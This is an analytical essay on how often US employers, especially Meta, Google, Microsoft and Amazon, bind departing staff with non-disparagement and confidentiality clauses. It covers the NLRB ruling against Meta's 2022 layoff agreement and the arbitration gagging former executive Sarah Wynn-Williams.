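The 31 percent figure for non-disparagement covenants is hard to reconcile with Spurling's experience. In the same survey, 75 percent of respondents said their policy required a release in exchange for severance. Even if every organisation that used a non-disparagement covenant also required a release, only about 41 percent of those requiring a release would have used the covenant.

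Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. Lee Hecht Harrison asked, "What type(s) of covenants does your organization provide?" and did not mention severance agreements. A human resources manager might not think of one sentence in a lawyer's letter as a covenant that the organisation provides. WorldatWork also abbreviates "non-disparagement agreement" as "NDA", which usually means "non-disclosure agreement", so a respondent who used the term that way could easily have ticked only "confidentiality". The 82 percent figure for confidentiality is also ambiguous, since it may cover trade secrets, the terms of severance, or both.

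The survey's sample included 127 people in retail and 104 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, but only 57 in technology. Lee Hecht Harrison did not break down the covenant figures by industry. Even if it had, the margin of error for a random sample of 57 would have been up to 13 percentage points either way. The survey gives good reason to doubt that nearly all American employers use non-disparagement clauses, but it is a poor guide to technology companies.

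Kalfen's 63 percent figure comes mainly from contracts in public filings, so it does not depend on anyone's memory or understanding of a question. Of the agreements with a non-disparagement clause, 85 percent set no end date. The contracts govern chief executives' employment, and most require the executive to sign a separate release before receiving severance. That release could add a non-disparagement clause to a contract that lacked one, so more than 63 percent of these executives may end up bound.

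Chief executives also have more bargaining power than almost anyone else. About a third of the agreements required the company to pay the executive's legal fees for negotiating the contract. So the clause could be more common in ordinary severance agreements than in chief executives' contracts, though nobody has counted both. Only 107 of the 500 companies had such an agreement with their chief executive, and Kalfen excluded 12 of those.

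### Why figures for NDAs do not settle the matter

The best-known figures in this field are for nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Balasubramanian and colleagues analysed a survey of workers and answers from 1,855 American companies. They found that 88 percent of the companies used NDAs with at least some employees, and about 71 percent used them with everyone. Neither sample was random. The workers were visitors to Payscale's website who wanted to know what they could earn, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, income and type of employer. The companies were much larger than average, with 47 percent having at least 100 employees, compared with about 2 percent of companies nationally.

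These surveys did not cover non-disparagement clauses. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention them as another kind of restriction but leave them out because they were studying how companies protect information and relationships.

Later accounts blur the difference between nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) calls both "NDAs" and reports that a majority of private-sector employers use them. Nondisclosure agreements alone could account for that majority. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026) still relies on the 2017 figures. Estimates vary even for nondisclosure agreements, the most heavily studied of these terms. According to HR Dive, a separate study by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices put the share of workers with NDAs at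 about 45 percent, 12 points lower than the Payscale figure.

People in computer and mathematical jobs were more likely to have an NDA than people in any other occupational group, at 72.8 percent. The figure was 65.1 percent in the information industry, which includes publishing and telecommunications as well as software. Employers that often use NDAs may well be more willing to ask for non-disparagement clauses too. This makes it more likely that non-disparagement clauses are more common in technology than the 31 percent average, but the NDA figures don't show by how much.

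### How many people leave with a promise of silence

The share of companies that use a clause differs from the share of departing employees who sign it. Severance is common in layoffs and much less common in other departures. In a 2020 survey by Lee Hecht Harrison (now LHH), 73 percent of respondents said that their company provided severance when it cut jobs or restructured, and 26 percent said that it did so for voluntary departures. By 2024, nearly 90 percent of organisations offered severance in at least some circumstances, according to LHH's survey of 500 American and 200 Canadian human resources leaders (LHH, 2024). These figures are shares of companies, so a company that once paid severance to a resigning vice-president might be among the 26 percent even if hundreds of other employees left with nothing.

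Wave had a similar practice, according to its co-founder, Lincoln Quirk. He said that people Wave fired or laid off had to accept the clauses to receive severance money. As far as he knew, Wave did not ask the same of current employees or of people who quit without severance. The law firms' habit of putting the clause in the severance template suggests that many startups work this way. A company may also seek silence from someone who resigns, as the Denver marketing director's did, but that company offered her new money in return. There is no good evidence that employees who resign and are offered nothing routinely sign non-disparagement clauses.

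In a layoff, by contrast, nearly everyone probably signs, as at Meta in 2022, but some people get the wording changed first. One former Wave employee persuaded the company to remove the non-disparagement clause from her agreement. She could afford to lose the money, her mother was a lawyer who had taught her to read contracts, and she thought very few people would have been as stubborn. Another former employee also objected, and Wave told him to take it up with someone else. He seems to have run out of time and accepted the agreement unchanged, although his family could have managed without the severance.

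Asking former employees what they signed would not produce a reliable count either, because some do not know and others may feel bound not to say. A participant in the Wave discussion had barely noticed the secrecy terms in their own severance agreement, and 8.5 percent of workers in the Payscale survey did not know whether they had an NDA. A better study would collect the agreements themselves from a random sample of laid-off workers, but many of them would have to breach a confidentiality clause to take part.

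Online reviews provide some indirect evidence. Sockin and colleagues studied Glassdoor reviews after California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped companies from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. In the published version, as summarised by the Upjohn Institute, average employer ratings fell by about 6 percent, mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, and reviewers became less likely to hide details about themselves. Negative information increased more in industries where NDAs were more common.

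The effect of a change in the law was visible across millions of reviews, so contracts must have been keeping many people quiet. But California's law, as Sockin and colleagues describe it, covered promises that employers required in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus. The study therefore can't separate people who agreed to stay quiet as a condition of work from those who did so in exchange for severance.

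## Meta's 2022 layoff agreement and its use against a former executive

A dispute over Meta's 2022 severance agreement went before a labour judge, so both the agreement's wording and the number of signers are public, which is rare. KGUN 9, an Arizona television station, reported that Meta laid off 7,511 employees in the United States between 21 August 2022 and 20 February 2023, and that 7,236 of them, about 96 percent, signed. The figures exclude supervisors because federal labour law does not protect them, so the total number of signers was probably higher.

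### The terms

The agreement was 11 pages long and offered "enhanced severance pay", according to HCAMag's *NLRB rules Meta's 7,200 confidentiality agreements unlawful*. The word "enhanced" suggests that people who refused to sign still received something, but how much signing added is unclear.

The law firm LCW reports in *Sections Of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause* (LCW, 2024) that signers could not make "any disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about Meta's products, its operation or the circumstances of their departure. This clause is broader than the startup letter's, which applies only to certain audiences. The word "critical" also covers mild complaints, such as a remark that an app is slow.

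The clause requiring signers to keep the terms confidential was narrower than the one in the startup letter. It let them discuss the terms with their spouse, immediate family, accountant or tax adviser, and with an arbitrator or court, but a laid-off engineer could not compare terms with a colleague who had lost a job on the same day. The non-disparagement clause had no such list of exceptions, so, as worded, she could not complain even to her husband about how Meta had handled the layoff. Neither clause had an end date.

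Meta included a savings clause, a statement that the rest of the contract does not take away certain legal rights. In it, Meta told signers that they could contact the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law, give it information and take part in its investigations. The savings clause was four pages away from one of the clauses it was supposed to limit and five pages away from the other.

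### Judge Gollin's ruling

A former employee who had signed the agreement filed a charge with the NLRB on 22 February 2023. The Board's prosecutors took up the case, and Andrew Gollin, one of its administrative law judges, ruled against Meta on 19 July 2024.

The case concerned when Meta offered the agreement as well as what it said. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, including those who have just lost their jobs. When Meta announced the layoffs on 9 November 2022, the National Labor Relations Board generally let employers offer departing staff confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, unless the employer had also violated their labour rights in some other way. On 21 February 2023, the day before the charge, the Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that even offering a severance agreement with broad clauses of this kind was unlawful. All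 of the counted layoffs came before that decision.

Gollin applied the new standard to the old agreements. LCW reports that he found the non-disparagement clause would discourage people from making comments to seek help and support from other employees, and the confidentiality clause would discourage them from discussing their terms with colleagues or the public. For example, laid-off recruiters who thought Meta had shortchanged them would need to compare their agreements and then complain to someone, and the clauses forbade both steps.

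Meta argued that its savings clause distinguished its agreement from the one in *McLaren Macomb*. Gollin disagreed, partly because the clause was too far from the restrictions to clarify them. His stronger reason was that the clause covered only dealings with the Board. The law also protects conversations between colleagues and appeals to the public, but the clause did not explain what signers could say in them.

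Moving a paragraph would fix the first defect, but the second is harder to fix. *Detrex Corp* (Buchalter, 2026), written by a law firm, describes a May 2026 ruling in which another of the Board's judges found that a general statement preserving labour rights did not save a company's severance agreement either. To satisfy these judges, a savings clause might have to state specifically that people can publicly criticise their pay, their managers and the layoff itself. The non-disparagement promise would then cover little criticism of Meta as an employer, although it could still cover attacks on the company's products.

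The objection to the ruling is that it was retroactive (DiFeliciantonio, 2024, *Meta nondisclosure layoff pacts violated law, judge rules*). An employer in Meta's position can say that it followed the rules in force in November 2022 and could not have known what the Board would decide three months later. Meta had also paid for the promises, and the signers would keep the money without keeping quiet. But the remedy was mild. Gollin ordered Meta to stop using the two clauses and post a notice that it would no longer enforce them. LCW mentions no fine or compensation, and the release of claims was not at issue. Applying a new rule to old contracts seems fair when the main effect is to stop future enforcement, but much less fair when the employer also has to pay a penalty.

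The ruling is not final, because a judge's decision does not bind the employer while an appeal to the Board is pending. The NLRB's case page, *Meta Platforms, Inc*, shows that Meta appealed on 13 September 2024 and filed its last brief on 11 October. The case was still open in January 2026, and the Board does not appear to have decided the appeal since. In *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026), an unrelated case, the Board took more than 21 months to rule on a judge's decision from June 2024. Meta's appeal has taken longer, though for most of 2025 the Board lacked enough members to decide cases. The 7,236 signers have therefore spent more than two years bound by clauses that a judge has found unlawful.

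The ruling has not required Meta to change its later agreements either. The agreements it offered in its 2025 and 2026 layoffs do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they still prohibit "critical" comments. Outten & Golden, which is looking for clients among the people laid off in 2026, warns that the agreements serve to limit Meta's legal exposure. The firm also questions whether Meta chose whom to lay off by using a program that logged employees' keystrokes and clicks. A general release might waive claims about that.

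### The executive's agreement

Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. Facebook fired her on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accuses executives of sexual harassment and describes the company's efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta says the book is full of false claims.

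Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her federal lawsuit against Meta, gives her side of the dispute and quotes much of the agreement. She had promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. Meta used a nearly identical phrase in its layoff agreement five years later, so thousands of ordinary employees signed a clause very close to the one it has enforced against a former director.

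Her non-disparagement clause had an exception for good-faith opinions she offered in later work, but only if they were "not disparaging", so the exception allowed almost nothing that the clause would otherwise forbid. The agreement also required disputes to go to private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge.

Meta also agreed not to issue internal or public statements containing critical comments about the former executive. On 10 March 2025, the day before her book came out in the United States, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone posted that the company had fired her "for poor performance and toxic behavior". That looks like a clear breach, although Meta could argue that she broke the agreement first. A mutual clause is little help to a former employee who would have to start a costly case of her own to enforce it.

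Meta says Wynn-Williams accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she also had to sign to keep her family's health cover and to claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on company business, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. If so, Facebook required her to promise silence before it would repay money it already owed her. She says it then refused to pay $310,953 of those expenses. The $780,000 could still serve as consideration for her promises.

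### The emergency order

The publisher, Macmillan, announced the book on 5 March 2025, and Meta began arbitration two days later. Nicholas Gowen, an emergency arbitrator, held a hearing on 11 March and issued an interim order the next day. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Wynn-Williams did not attend. Wynn-Williams says Meta sent notice of the hearing to a defunct email address and then sent the order to a working one.

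Gowen found that Meta was likely to win its claim that the former executive had broken the contract, and that the company would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. He did not decide whether the book was true, because Meta's claim did not depend on that. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order barred disparaging comments whether or not she believed them.

Meta has twice overstated this result. Stone wrote that the ruling "affirms" that the "false and defamatory" book should never have appeared, but Gowen did not find that the book was false or defamatory. *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. Gowen had found only that Meta would probably be able to prove a breach.

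The table shows what the order covers, including how the arbitrators later interpreted it.

| Activity | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| Criticising Meta, its staff or its products | Barred, even if the criticism is true, apart from exceptions in the agreement |
| Promoting *Careless People* | Barred |
| Publishing or distributing the book | Barred as far as she controls it |
| Critical comments she has already made | She must retract them as far as she can |
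| Informal talks with legislators | Barred, as Gowen later suggested |
| Speaking about AI and other policy subjects | Allowed, but risky if the event is likely to help sell the book |
| Macmillan's sale and promotion of the book | Not covered |

Gowen had no power over Macmillan because the publisher had not signed the severance agreement. Macmillan said that the order "has no impact on Macmillan" and that it would keep promoting the book (Fortune, 2025). *Careless People* then topped the New York Times bestseller list. Meta did, however, stop Wynn-Williams from answering questions about her allegations. She says that she has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book and that Macmillan has cut back its publicity.

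The writers' organisation PEN America criticised Meta for trying to stop the promotion of a book while presenting itself as a defender of free speech. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not address Meta's contractual argument that the former executive accepted money in return for staying quiet.

### Legislators and public events

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order, and on 31 March 2025 he refused. According to Wynn-Williams, he also suggested that she could not talk informally with US and European legislators, because they might repeat the book's statements in public. Nine days later she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Meta declined to say at the time whether it would seek penalties for the testimony, and the penalties it has since requested concern public events. However, she says she turned down invitations from the British and European parliaments. The order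 may therefore have kept information from lawmakers without stopping formal testimony.

The two sides paused the arbitration for mediation, but by March 2026 Meta was accusing her of "flagrant violations". It objected to appearances in the United Kingdom where, she says, she discussed subjects such as AI and digital warfare and never mentioned Meta or her book. Meta based its case partly on other people bringing up the book, holding a copy or using its cover in publicity. It asked for $1,500 per violation, its legal fees and any income she had earned from the events.

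That request came on top of the $50,000 in liquidated damages that Meta was already seeking for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the $780,000 Meta says it paid her. Breaches in a book are hard to count, because the whole memoir could be one breach or each critical passage could be a separate one. LCW mentions no fixed sum for each breach in the 2022 layoff agreement, so it is unclear whether laid-off employees who signed it face a similar risk.

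In April 2026 a second arbitrator, who had taken over the case, said that the former executive would probably violate the order by appearing anywhere if she should know that the book would be on sale there or that her presence would encourage sales. She then asked the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, not to sell the book, and it agreed. On 31 May she sat on a panel there with two critics of Meta and said nothing. Meta asked for further penalties, arguing that the episode had drawn attention to her and increased the book's sales. It also wanted her to disclose planned appearances in advance.

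Her silence probably did attract publicity, as Meta argued, but cancelling would have attracted some too, as she pointed out. Because the order did not define "promoting", a person trying to obey it could not safely attend an event even if invited to talk about something else. The order has restricted her more than the wording of the clause she signed, which covered only her own comments.

### The lawsuit

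Wynn-Williams sued Meta on 25 June 2026 to overturn the order and to have the severance agreement declared unenforceable. Her lawyers also announced a request to suspend the order while the case continues (Selendy Gay, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2026).

One of her arguments relies on Gollin's ruling. She contends that if the clause violated the labour rights of laid-off staff, nearly identical wording in her own agreement is unlawful too. But federal labour law does not protect supervisors, and she was a director who at least nominally led policy teams in Asia and Latin America. She replies that she could not hire, fire or direct people on her own judgment because her boss had to approve those decisions. The employees in the 2022 case did not have to prove that they lacked such authority.

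She also relies on California's Silenced No More Act, which bars severance terms that prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The act took effect in January 2022, more than four years after she signed, so she wants a court to apply it to an older contract. Even if the court agrees, the act would protect her account of harassment more clearly than her account of Facebook's dealings with China.

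Facebook said in 2018 that it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 Meta told shareholders that it did not require "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. About seven months after the 2022 statement, Meta asked thousands of people it was laying off to promise not to criticise the company. Meta can answer that a severance agreement is not an employment agreement and that nobody has to sign one. That reading is defensible, but it makes the assurance to shareholders much less valuable.

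Her broadest argument is that the order violates the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. Meta is a private company, and people can generally agree to stay quiet for money. But she argues that the amendment also limits an arbitrator's order that depends on a court for enforcement, and that no court could have issued such a broad ban on future speech before anyone had decided whether the book broke the agreement. Meta responds, according to Law360, that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000.

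A federal judge heard both sides on 20 August 2026. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October, but no ruling from the court or the arbitrator appears to be public. On 4 December, Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, described the former executive as still living under the order. Wilkins quoted the executive's Guardian essay from a week earlier: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

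### What the dispute shows about enforcement

Meta obtained a ban on a former employee's speech within five days of requesting it, and did not have to prove that anything she had written was false. The lawyer Natalie Groot expected a court to require proof that the speech was imminent. The publisher's announcement provided that proof, though Meta went to an arbitrator instead of a court. The clause can therefore be enforced, at least temporarily, although no court has yet upheld the order.

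The dispute is much weaker evidence of the risk to a laid-off engineer who complains online. Wynn-Williams had worked closely with the company's leaders and had a major publisher for her book of allegations about them, so Meta had far more reason to pursue her than someone whose post a few hundred people might read. No similar case against any of the 7,236 signers appears to be public, but arbitration is private, so there could have been some. Her case became widely known partly because Meta posted the order on its website.

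Wynn-Williams says that for years before Meta tried to enforce the clause, it deterred her from speaking fully about what she had seen. She did not report to the Securities and Exchange Commission until April 2024. If a senior executive with access to lawyers stayed quiet that long, a clause that Meta never enforces could easily silence a junior employee too.

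## What is known of the terms at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Much less is public about what Google, Microsoft and Amazon ask laid-off employees to sign than about Meta's 2022 agreement. The record is mainly statements the companies made in 2022, plus a court order, an allegation in a labour case and a few lines that Google's parent, Alphabet, quoted from its own contracts. Nearly all of it predates the three companies' layoffs since late 2022, so it may not describe more recent agreements.

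Contract wording is the best evidence of what a signer promised. A company's description of its own contract is weaker, because the company chooses which parts to describe. Court and agency records can preserve the wording too, but they often repeat one side's allegations. General remarks about the industry are weaker still. In the Fortune article that opened with the layoffs at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, Amy Spurling called non-disparagement "a very, very standard clause", but she was describing severance agreements in general, and the article quotes nothing from those companies' contracts. Business Insider's 2021 collection included documents from Google workers, but those may have been agreements they signed when they joined.

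### The shareholder proposals

In 2022, investors asked several technology companies to report on the risks of their "concealment clauses". Amazon printed the investors' proposal in its proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The proposal defined concealment clauses as any employment or post-employment agreement that would limit workers' ability to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, which could include arbitration, non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A board that opposes a proposal normally explains why in the proxy statement. These explanations are more reliable than ordinary publicity because a materially misleading one can lead to a lawsuit under securities law, but boards can still leave things out.

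The investors argued partly on financial grounds, noting that Pinterest had paid $22.5 million to settle a former executive's discrimination lawsuit, after years of requiring secrecy from employees who settled such claims. But their request covered only unlawful conduct, so a company could grant it in full and still forbid a former engineer to say that its products are bad or that it handled a layoff callously.

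Support varied widely. Nearly two-thirds of voting IBM shareholders backed a similar proposal, according to Fortune (2022). Ranking Digital Rights (2022), a group that assesses technology companies' human rights policies, reported that the proposal at Twitter also won a majority. Later the same year, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter still asked laid-off staff to agree to strict non-disparagement and confidentiality terms.

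At Alphabet, the proposal received 12 percent of the vote, according to *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in the database of the investor network PRI. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, account for much of the low support. The sponsor of another proposal in Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022) put their combined voting power at over 51 percent. If both founders voted against, at least about a quarter of the other votes were in favour.

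### Google

In 2020, Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit alleging that directors and officers had failed in their duties, partly over multi-million-dollar severance for male executives accused of assaulting female employees. Under the settlement in *In re Alphabet Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Superior Court of California, County of Santa Clara, 2020), Google agreed to "continue to limit its use of confidentiality restrictions" when settling sexual harassment and retaliation claims, and to let complainants discuss the underlying facts and the reporting process.

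This does little for most people in a mass layoff, because it applies when Google settles a claim and they have not made one. Google promised only to encourage Alphabet's other subsidiaries to do the same. It had to keep the measures for only five years after the settlement took effect, and that period has probably ended.

The same court order includes a sentence from the exit contract of a Google senior vice-president who resigned in 2014. The sentence allowed him to describe his departure as voluntary but required Google's communications staff to approve in advance anything he wrote about it. This is stricter than a non-disparagement clause in that it covers neutral and even flattering statements, but looser in that it does not cover spoken ones. The order records no accusation of misconduct against the executive. His contract is poor evidence of what an engineer signed in 2023, and the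 same caution applies to the executive agreements that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Alphabet's reply to the 2022 proposal is more useful because it quotes the agreements that Google used more widely. According to Alphabet, Google's severance and settlement agreements state that "nothing in this Agreement prevents you from disclosing the facts or circumstances" underlying claims of sexual assault, sexual harassment, workplace harassment or discrimination, failure to prevent harassment or discrimination, or retaliation for reporting or opposing either. This goes further than the 2020 commitment because it adds discrimination and covers severance as well as settlements.

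Google's severance agreement probably also contains a confidentiality clause, a non-disparagement clause or both, since the exception would otherwise have little to limit. Alphabet did not quote either one, and its lawyers might have added the exception as a precaution, so this inference is uncertain.

The exception in the quoted contract is narrower than Alphabet's summary of it. The board told shareholders that the agreements do not prohibit people from disclosing facts underlying claims of harassment or discrimination, but the contract refers to "your claim or action". Someone who watched a manager harass a colleague has no such claim, so the exception may not cover what they saw. The exception also protects "facts or circumstances" rather than opinions. A former employee could describe what a manager did, but the exception would not clearly allow them to criticize Google's leadership.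 It does not cover an engineer's concern that a product is dangerous.

Alphabet also quoted a promise that employees can discuss "terms, wages, and working conditions", but attributed it to Google's employment agreement. That promise doesn't show whether a laid-off employee may tell a colleague how much severance they received.

Whistle Stop Capital, the investment firm that sponsored the proposal, agreed in a letter to shareholders, *Alphabet Inc. Exempt Solicitation* (2022), that the policy "significantly reduces concerns". The firm still urged them to vote for the proposal, which it had kept on the ballot because Alphabet would not commit to publishing the policy anywhere except in its opposing statement. That statement appeared on page 82 of the proxy statement, where few laid-off employees are likely to look for their rights.

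Whistle Stop Capital also noted that the policy might not cover contractors or staff at Alphabet's other businesses. Contractors outnumbered Google's full-time employees by about 130,000 to 123,000, according to one 2020 press count. The other businesses then included the AI laboratory DeepMind. A former DeepMind employee had told the Financial Times that the company threatened her with disciplinary action if she revealed details of her harassment complaint to anyone there, including her manager. DeepMind said it regretted giving her incorrect guidance. Her account concerns an internal complaint, not a severance agreement, but it shows why Whistle Stop Capital wanted to know whether Google's policy applied at DeepMind.

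Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts less than a year after that proxy statement. The agreements for US staff presumably kept the quoted exception, but whether they contained a non-disparagement clause is unknown.

The same is true of Google's later voluntary exits. A spokesperson, Courtenay Mencini, told Fortune (2025) that several teams were offering US employees a "voluntary exit program with severance". According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security*, more than 70,000 employees have received such offers, nearly six times the number of jobs in the 2023 cuts. As with Microsoft's retirement offer, people who decline keep their jobs, at least for now.

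*Google Is Handing Out Buyouts* (Shibu, 2026) reports that a February 2026 offer to Google's global business organisation was meant for staff who were not fully persuaded by the company's pace and its focus on AI. A non-disparagement clause in that agreement would bind people Google had picked partly because they might disagree with its direction.

### Microsoft

In June 2022, Microsoft narrowed the confidentiality terms in its US settlement and separation agreements. Pannoni and Coleman, in *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives*, explained that agreements resolving disputes or providing separation benefits "had typically included confidentiality provisions". From then on, the US agreements would no longer contain confidentiality language that stopped workers from disclosing alleged sexual assault, harassment, discrimination, retaliation or breaches of the rules on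 pay and hours, provided that workers "perceive" the conduct to be illegal.

The word "perceive" helps workers considerably, because a former employee who describes what she believes is illegal harassment does not have to show that a court would agree. Microsoft's announcement also does not limit her to her own experience, whereas Google's phrase "your claim or action" may. Someone who saw a colleague harassed, or who thinks Microsoft underpaid their whole team for overtime, seems free to discuss it.

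Microsoft can still keep other matters confidential under the announcement, including the size of a severance payment. The announcement does not cover lawful but unpleasant conduct, such as a badly run reorganisation, or other kinds of illegal conduct, such as accounting fraud. It applies only to workers in the United States.

Pannoni and Coleman do not mention non-disparagement, so the announcement doesn't establish whether Microsoft's agreements contained such a clause before June 2022 or contain one now. If they do, an employee who accuses a manager of harassment would be disclosing alleged illegal conduct, which Microsoft said it would allow, but also disparaging the manager. Enforcing the clause against that accusation would defeat Microsoft's stated purpose for the change, which was to encourage people to come forward. Microsoft would not contradict that purpose by enforcing the clause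 against complaints about strategy or product quality.

Microsoft was also vague about old agreements. In the same announcement, it promised to remove non-compete clauses from US employee agreements, except those of its most senior leaders, and to stop enforcing existing ones. On confidentiality, it said only that its agreements "no longer include" the language, so someone who had signed in 2019 could not tell whether Microsoft would still enforce it. The lawyers who wrote the non-compete passage clearly knew how to release people from an old clause, so the omission may have been deliberate.

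The change was also not purely voluntary. GeekWire noted that a law targeting the practice took effect that week in Washington, Microsoft's home state. ITPro's *Microsoft overhauls staff contracts, abandons 'non-compete clauses' to comply with state laws* identified the law as House Bill 1795 and pointed out that Microsoft had not mentioned it. Microsoft still deserves some credit for applying the change to all its US agreements when it could have limited it to states that required it.

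Information about the recent layoffs mostly concerns money. Tilo describes pay, health cover and stock vesting for the roughly 4,800 roles that Microsoft cut in July 2026, but not what people had to promise in return. Amy Coleman, who co-wrote the 2022 announcement and was by then chief people officer, said that those affected would receive "financial support and resources". Executives at level 68 and above have a separate package, so even a leaked copy of the ordinary agreement might not show what they sign. The 2022 commitment should still apply to all these agreements unless Microsoft has reversed it, but their non-disparagement terms are unknown, as are those of the voluntary retirement programme that Microsoft ran earlier in the year.

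### Amazon

Amazon is the only one of the three to have publicly confirmed, though reluctantly, that it uses non-disparagement clauses when people leave. Governance Intelligence's *Amazon seeks go-ahead to omit shareholder proposals* (2022) reported that the company had asked the SEC to let it leave 12 shareholder proposals out of its proxy statement, including the one on concealment clauses. That proposal still appeared in the proxy statement, where Amazon argued that it had already written the report the investors wanted.

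In that report, Amazon (2022) said that it used confidentiality clauses, "including non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses", in severance agreements and in settlements of employees' claims. It acknowledged that these clauses could restrict people from publicly discussing allegations of unlawful acts. Amazon called it "common practice" to ask people who accept such agreements not to repeat their allegations publicly or make new ones. They can still report concerns to regulators and law enforcement.

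A ban on new allegations goes well beyond settling a dispute. As Amazon describes its terms, if a former employee learned a year after leaving that the company had paid the men on her team more than the women, she could report it to a government agency but not to a newspaper.

She would have been freer to speak while she still worked at Amazon, whose communications policy lets employees write about their experiences on sites such as Glassdoor and Twitter and adds that they "are encouraged to do so". An employee could therefore post a critical account with the company's permission and, days later, lose the right to repeat it by signing a severance agreement.

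Amazon described its use of these clauses as "limited", but the report contains no figures. The company may have meant that it uses the clauses in only two kinds of agreement, which could still cover a very large number of people. Within eight months it was cutting about 18,000 jobs. If every US severance agreement in that round contained the clause, the word "limited" would have been misleading to shareholders. Amazon also said the agreements were "often (but not always) individually negotiated", which is hard to imagine in a layoff of that size. It did not say whether everyone in a mass layoff gets the clause, and the terms of its 2022–2023 and 2025–2026 layoff agreements are otherwise unknown.

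The report may also be out of date. Amazon last updated it on 8 May 2022, about a month before the new law took effect in Washington, where Amazon, like Microsoft, is based. Amazon said it used the clauses "in compliance with local laws", so it has probably had to allow Washington employees more freedom since then. It is unclear whether Amazon followed Microsoft in extending that freedom to employees in other states.

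Amazon told shareholders that it had sent the report to the proposal's sponsors and asked them to withdraw, but that they had refused. However, PRI's *AMAZON.COM, INC* lists the proposal as withdrawn. The sponsors may have changed their minds after Amazon printed the proxy statement, or the database may be wrong.

One case gives some evidence of what Amazon offers people it pushes out for poor performance. An article from The Verge, reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes an NLRB complaint over Amazon's treatment of an employee who had helped to organise a walkout against its return-to-office rules. The complaint, which is not a ruling, alleges that Amazon put the employee on a performance improvement plan and later offered nine weeks' salary in exchange for a resignation, a severance agreement and a "global release". The quoted passage does not show whether the agreement included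 confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, although a company might well want them from an employee who had just helped to organise such a protest.

Amazon's hiring agreements are much better documented, but they are not severance agreements. On 2 December 2025, an NLRB judge ruled that the hiring agreements unlawfully restricted workers' right to discuss working conditions and organise (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon's Workplace Gag Order Violates Labor Law, Judge Says*, 2025). The judge noted in *Amazon.com Services LLC* (Sorg-Graves, 2025) that the agreements did not address "the expression of negative comments", which supports Amazon's claim that it does not ask new hires to agree not to disparage it.

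One clause in the hourly workers' agreement could still restrict their criticism of Amazon after they leave. For 18 months, they may not encourage any customer to stop doing business with the company, and "customer" includes anyone who was a customer during their employment. A former warehouse worker who called for a boycott could therefore breach the clause without having signed a severance agreement.

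The ruling also gives reason for caution about Amazon's descriptions of its contracts. In 2022, the company wrote that its hiring agreements let employees publicly discuss any concerns about unlawful conduct. But the version that salaried staff signed at the time exempted only the terms of the "Employee's own employment" from confidentiality. Sorg-Graves found that a reasonable employee would take this to forbid discussion of colleagues' pay. Employees who suspected that Amazon was paying women less would have needed to discuss colleagues' pay to find out.

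### The known terms side by side

Of the known exceptions, Microsoft's gives former employees the most freedom to speak publicly about mistreatment at work. Google's covers fewer subjects and may apply only to the signer's own claim. The exception Amazon described protects reports to the authorities but not public statements. None of the three clearly allows a former employee to warn the public about an unsafe product, the kind of disclosure that has most concerned critics of AI developers' exit terms.

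In the table, "unknown" means that the evidence does not show whether the agreement contains the clause. State and federal law may also give workers rights that do not appear in the contracts.

| Company | Non-disparagement | Confidentiality of terms | Known exceptions | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Facts underlying the signer's claim of sexual assault, harassment, discrimination or related retaliation | Good for the exception, which Alphabet quoted in 2022; none for the rest |
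| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown; agreements typically had some confidentiality provisions before June 2022 | In the US, workplace harassment, sexual assault, discrimination, retaliation or pay violations that the signer perceives as illegal | Moderate: company statement from 2022, without contract text |
| Amazon | Used in severance agreements as of 2022; unknown whether in all of them | Unknown | Reports to regulators and law enforcement | Moderate: company statements from 2022, without contract text |
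| Meta (2022 layoffs) | Yes, covering "critical" comments to anyone | Yes | Dealings with the NLRB; for the terms only, also immediate family, tax advisers, arbitrators and courts | Strong: contract wording in an agency case |

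## Whether routine clauses are lawful and enforced

Most severance templates contain a non-disparagement clause, but since February 2023 federal labour law has barred American companies from offering a broad one to most of their employees. A company that offers one anyway usually risks little more than an order to withdraw it. Companies also seem to sue few of the people who sign, but the clauses can still keep people quiet.

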